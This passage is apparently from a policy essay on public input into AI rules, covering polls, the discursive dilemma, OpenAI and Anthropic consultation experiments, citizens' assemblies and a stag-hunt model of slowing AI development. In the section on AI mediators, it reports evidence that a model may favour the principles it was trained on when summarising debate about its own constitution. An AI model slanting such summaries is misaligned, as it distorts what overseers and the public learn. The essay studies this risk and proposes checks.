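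Views on AI in general do not look very stable, in the sense of staying the same when a question is reworded or asked a month later. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026, each with its own wording. The share of adults who thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. Some of this spread may reflect timing or different samples.

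The stability of participants' rankings also affects how to read OpenAI's 80% agreement figure. If participants ranked the same replies again a month later and matched their earlier rankings 82% of the time, the model's rankings would match theirs about as often as their two sets of rankings matched each other, and little of the remaining disagreement would be about the rules. If they matched 98% of the time, nearly all of the disagreement would be real rather than due to participants' inconsistency.

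A representative sample is hard to get because most people do not think much about AI. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters. Voters in both parties wanted the public rather than Silicon Valley billionaires to decide the future of AI, but they ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. An organisation founded by a politician known for clashing with the AI industry commissioned the poll, but the low ranking is more believable because it hardly helps that organisation's cause. An open website would mostly attract enthusiasts and opponents, so organisers need to recruit people at random and probably pay them.

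Consistency is the least obvious problem, because a group can contradict itself even if none of its members does. Suppose people vote on three statements about political adverts:

| Share of voters | A chatbot should help with anything harmless | An advert tailored to one voter is harmless | A chatbot should write such adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
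| One third | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Every voter here is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A high threshold makes the contradiction less likely but does not remove the difficulty. If 85% of each group accept the first statement and 85% accept the second, at least 70% of each group must accept both, and those people must also accept the third if they are consistent. But with 70% support in each of two groups, the third statement could score as little as 0.49, far below Anthropic's cut-off of 0.723. The constitution would then include the two general principles without the specific rule that follows from them, and the model would have to decide about the adverts by itself.

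Citizens could instead choose between whole documents. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would train for three months, then serve for two years and select three constitutions from a pool. A document written by one careful team is more likely to be coherent than a list of separately popular statements. However, citizens could not add anything, and some of the candidate constitutions would come from the AI companies.

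### A company that has promised nothing

In rulemaking, patents and lawmaking, public input changed most when the question was narrow and the body that had to respond could act without anyone else's approval. AI companies can act alone more easily than almost any public authority. OpenAI can change its Model Spec without a vote in parliament, where Taiwan's alcohol bill and Iceland's constitution stalled. It also asked the public fairly narrow questions in 2025, and the answers led to specific changes.

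The companies have no duty to respond to public input, whereas a US agency that ignores a serious comment may have to defend its rule in court. OpenAI did give reasons for refusing two popular proposals, which is close to what an agency must do, but it could have said nothing. Two essays in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's collection *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* discuss earlier government platforms in the United States and Singapore. They warn that people can participate online without influencing decisions unless an institution commits itself to the results. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* likewise argues that voluntary experiments are not enough. It was written by developers of Stanford's deliberation platform, who would benefit from a requirement to consult, but the policy record supports them on this point.

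A company also has a commercial stake in the answer. If the public wanted a chatbot to end long conversations with lonely users, for example, the developer might lose subscribers by agreeing. Neither experiment tested such a proposal, so nobody knows how either company would react.

### A principle that can be tested

AI is easier to study than most policy in one respect. The national study of 20 mph zones needed comparison areas that resembled the towns with new limits, whereas Anthropic could train two models that differed only in their constitutions and give both the same prompts. A developer can also build a model just to see how it behaves, which Rittel said nobody can do with a freeway, and then discard it.

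That makes it possible to measure whether public input changed a model's behaviour. No one established whether vTaiwan's consultation on Uber changed the taxi rules that followed it. Measuring a change in the model would not show whether the change helped people, however. A model that presents both sides of a dispute might leave its users better informed, or it might only make them less interested. A company could find out by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two versions and testing what they knew some weeks later.

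Writing a principle down also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI says that training may lag behind the Model Spec, accidentally teach the wrong lesson, or fail to cover unusual situations. It has published tests that compare its models' behaviour with each section of the document. Outsiders can use such tests to catch a company that adopts a public principle in writing but neglects it in training.

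A citizens' group would find it harder to do the training itself. Anthropic's team doubted that it could have trained its two models without close help from the people who invented the method. Early versions replied to the word "hey" by apologising for harmful remarks they had not made, because the training data gave too much weight to avoiding harm. Even with a well-drafted constitution, the group would therefore still depend on a developer's skill and goodwill.

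The policy record is a fairly good guide to whether a company will act on public input, because that depends on who holds power and what they have promised. It is less useful for predicting whether anyone will be able to see the effect of that input.

### An AI that mediates a debate about AI

OpenAI used its own model to interpret its rules, compare them with the participants' views, draft changes and judge whether people's comments supported a change. Any bias in the model could have affected each of these steps. An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine would have a similar influence on a group discussing how AI should behave.

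The Anthropic experiment offers a little evidence that this danger is real. The researchers showed both models principles that appeared only in the public's constitution. The model trained on that constitution tended to agree with them, while the other tended to disagree. The test used only a few hand-picked prompts, but it suggests that a model may favour the principles it was trained on. If Claude summarised a public debate about its own constitution, it might treat objections to the present text less generously than support for it, even if nobody at Anthropic intended this.

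Models may also share a narrow outlook. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some models were more secular or more individualist than any of those societies, and they tended to reflect a narrower range of moral views than people hold. Using models from several companies would reduce the influence of any one company's rules, but it would not correct a bias that all the models share.

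The organisers of a consultation could check for both problems by having people summarise a random sample of the original comments, then comparing their summary with the AI's. They could also give the same comments to two models trained on different constitutions, like Anthropic's. If each summary leaned towards its own model's rules, the organisers would know not to rely on either.

### A global constitution in three stages

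Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* for governing AI through randomly chosen citizens. Three years later, Landemore proposed a faster plan. In its first stage, chatbots that already have about a billion users each would ask people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Models would turn the answers into an interim constitution within months, with separate results for each region. In the second stage, people would discuss the draft online with AI facilitators. In the third, national assemblies and referendums would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the interim constitution.

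Landemore raises the main objections, including that chatbot users are not a fair sample of humanity, so the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that most early democratic constitutions excluded women, and later generations corrected the exclusion and built on those constitutions instead of throwing them out. They did, but the correction often took more than a century, which is a long time to wait for a technology she considers urgent. A first draft also tends to shape what follows, as the organisers' own statements may have done in Taiwan's poll on Uber.

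One objection is that nobody could see how a model turned millions of answers into a text. Landemore replies that several models could debate the draft and leave a record of the positions they took and abandoned, and that researchers could inspect the models' internal workings. Landemore accepts that these remedies are incomplete, since a few companies would still control the models, and relies on the later stages to supply human reasons. Without those stages, the result would be a constitution that AI companies had collected, summarised and published.

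Landemore also tells Anthropic that its 2023 experiment is evidence that public input "can make a model better". The evidence is weak, because the improvement was small and came from one model's results on one test of bias. Fairness to the people the rules affect is a stronger reason to ask the public.

### An assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the industry needed to moderate its pace. Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that labs and governments are caught in a stag hunt, a game theory scenario in which hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. They all prefer the stag and chase the hare only when they doubt the others will stay.

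Some invented numbers show how much depends on trust. Suppose that a shared slowdown is worth 3 to a lab, racing is worth 2 whatever the others do, and slowing down while a rival races is worth nothing. If *p* is the probability that every rival slows down:

Value of slowing down = 3 × *p*

Value of racing = 2

A lab should slow down only if *p*, the chance that all its rivals keep their word, is above two thirds. If it has four rivals and each is 90% likely to keep its word, *p* is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, so the lab should still race. At 95% each, *p* rises to 81% and the lab should slow down, so a small gain in confidence can change everyone's decision.

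Landemore and Tang conclude that the labs need verification and a witness all sides believe. Both companies have promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But evaluators who are engaged by a lab and judge it by its own risk thresholds will not reassure a rival government. The essay proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

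The argument fails if being ahead alone is worth more than a shared slowdown. If being ahead alone were worth 4 in the example instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whether or not the rivals slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which reassurance can't solve. President Trump, whom Hendrix quotes, seems to see the contest this way: "whoever wins AI, wins." Landemore and Tang answer that a lead won by racing might ruin everyone, including the leader. Whether governments come to believe this depends on how dangerous they think the technology is, and an assembly could influence that only indirectly.

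Randomly chosen citizens also cannot inspect a data centre or judge whether a model is dangerous. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes a sensible division of labour. Assemblies would set values and limits in advance and later review whether institutions had kept to them, while experts made technical diagnoses and officials handled emergencies. On the pace of AI, citizens might decide how much risk of catastrophe to accept for a given benefit, and evaluators would judge whether a particular model exceeded that risk. Citizens would still have to trust the evaluators' estimates, which the rivals in the stag hunt doubt.

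No one would have to obey an assembly's verdict. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, identifies a similar weakness in a standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up. The companies modelled it on the US financial industry's self-regulator, which works because a government agency oversees it, but the AI body has no such overseer. Landemore's response to this problem, in the case of the global constitution, is that a text can gain force without courts, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did over decades when governments and campaigners invoked it. That process may be too slow for a decision about next year's models.

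The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates too much on random selection and deliberation, as in assemblies, and should pay more attention to lasting publics and how they shape collective behaviour. An assembly disbands after a limited time, whereas a party or a union still exists if a company later breaks its word. The two can work together, though, if lasting organisations campaign for what an assembly recommends.

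### Tang and the Citizens' Track

In a September 2026 interview, summarised by SayIt, Tang said that AI uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating and should get the computing power meant for poorly understood systems. Tang also holds that what AI does must be open to checking. In *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, Tang (2026) adds that voluntary pledges will not hold, because whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead. Tang's model is the Montreal Protocol, which set dates for phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Protocol is a treaty between governments, so it is better evidence for binding rules than for assemblies, though an assembly would matter if it made a treaty easier to agree.

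The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to become a regular part of international AI governance, so that they have the link to authority that is now missing. Its white paper, summarised by the Social Science Research Council, argues that without public participation both the use and the regulation of AI will lack legitimacy and risk a backlash. In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum, and in September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. The toolkit may produce good discussions whatever the forum decides, but their influence on policy will depend on whether governments at the forum agree to respond to them.
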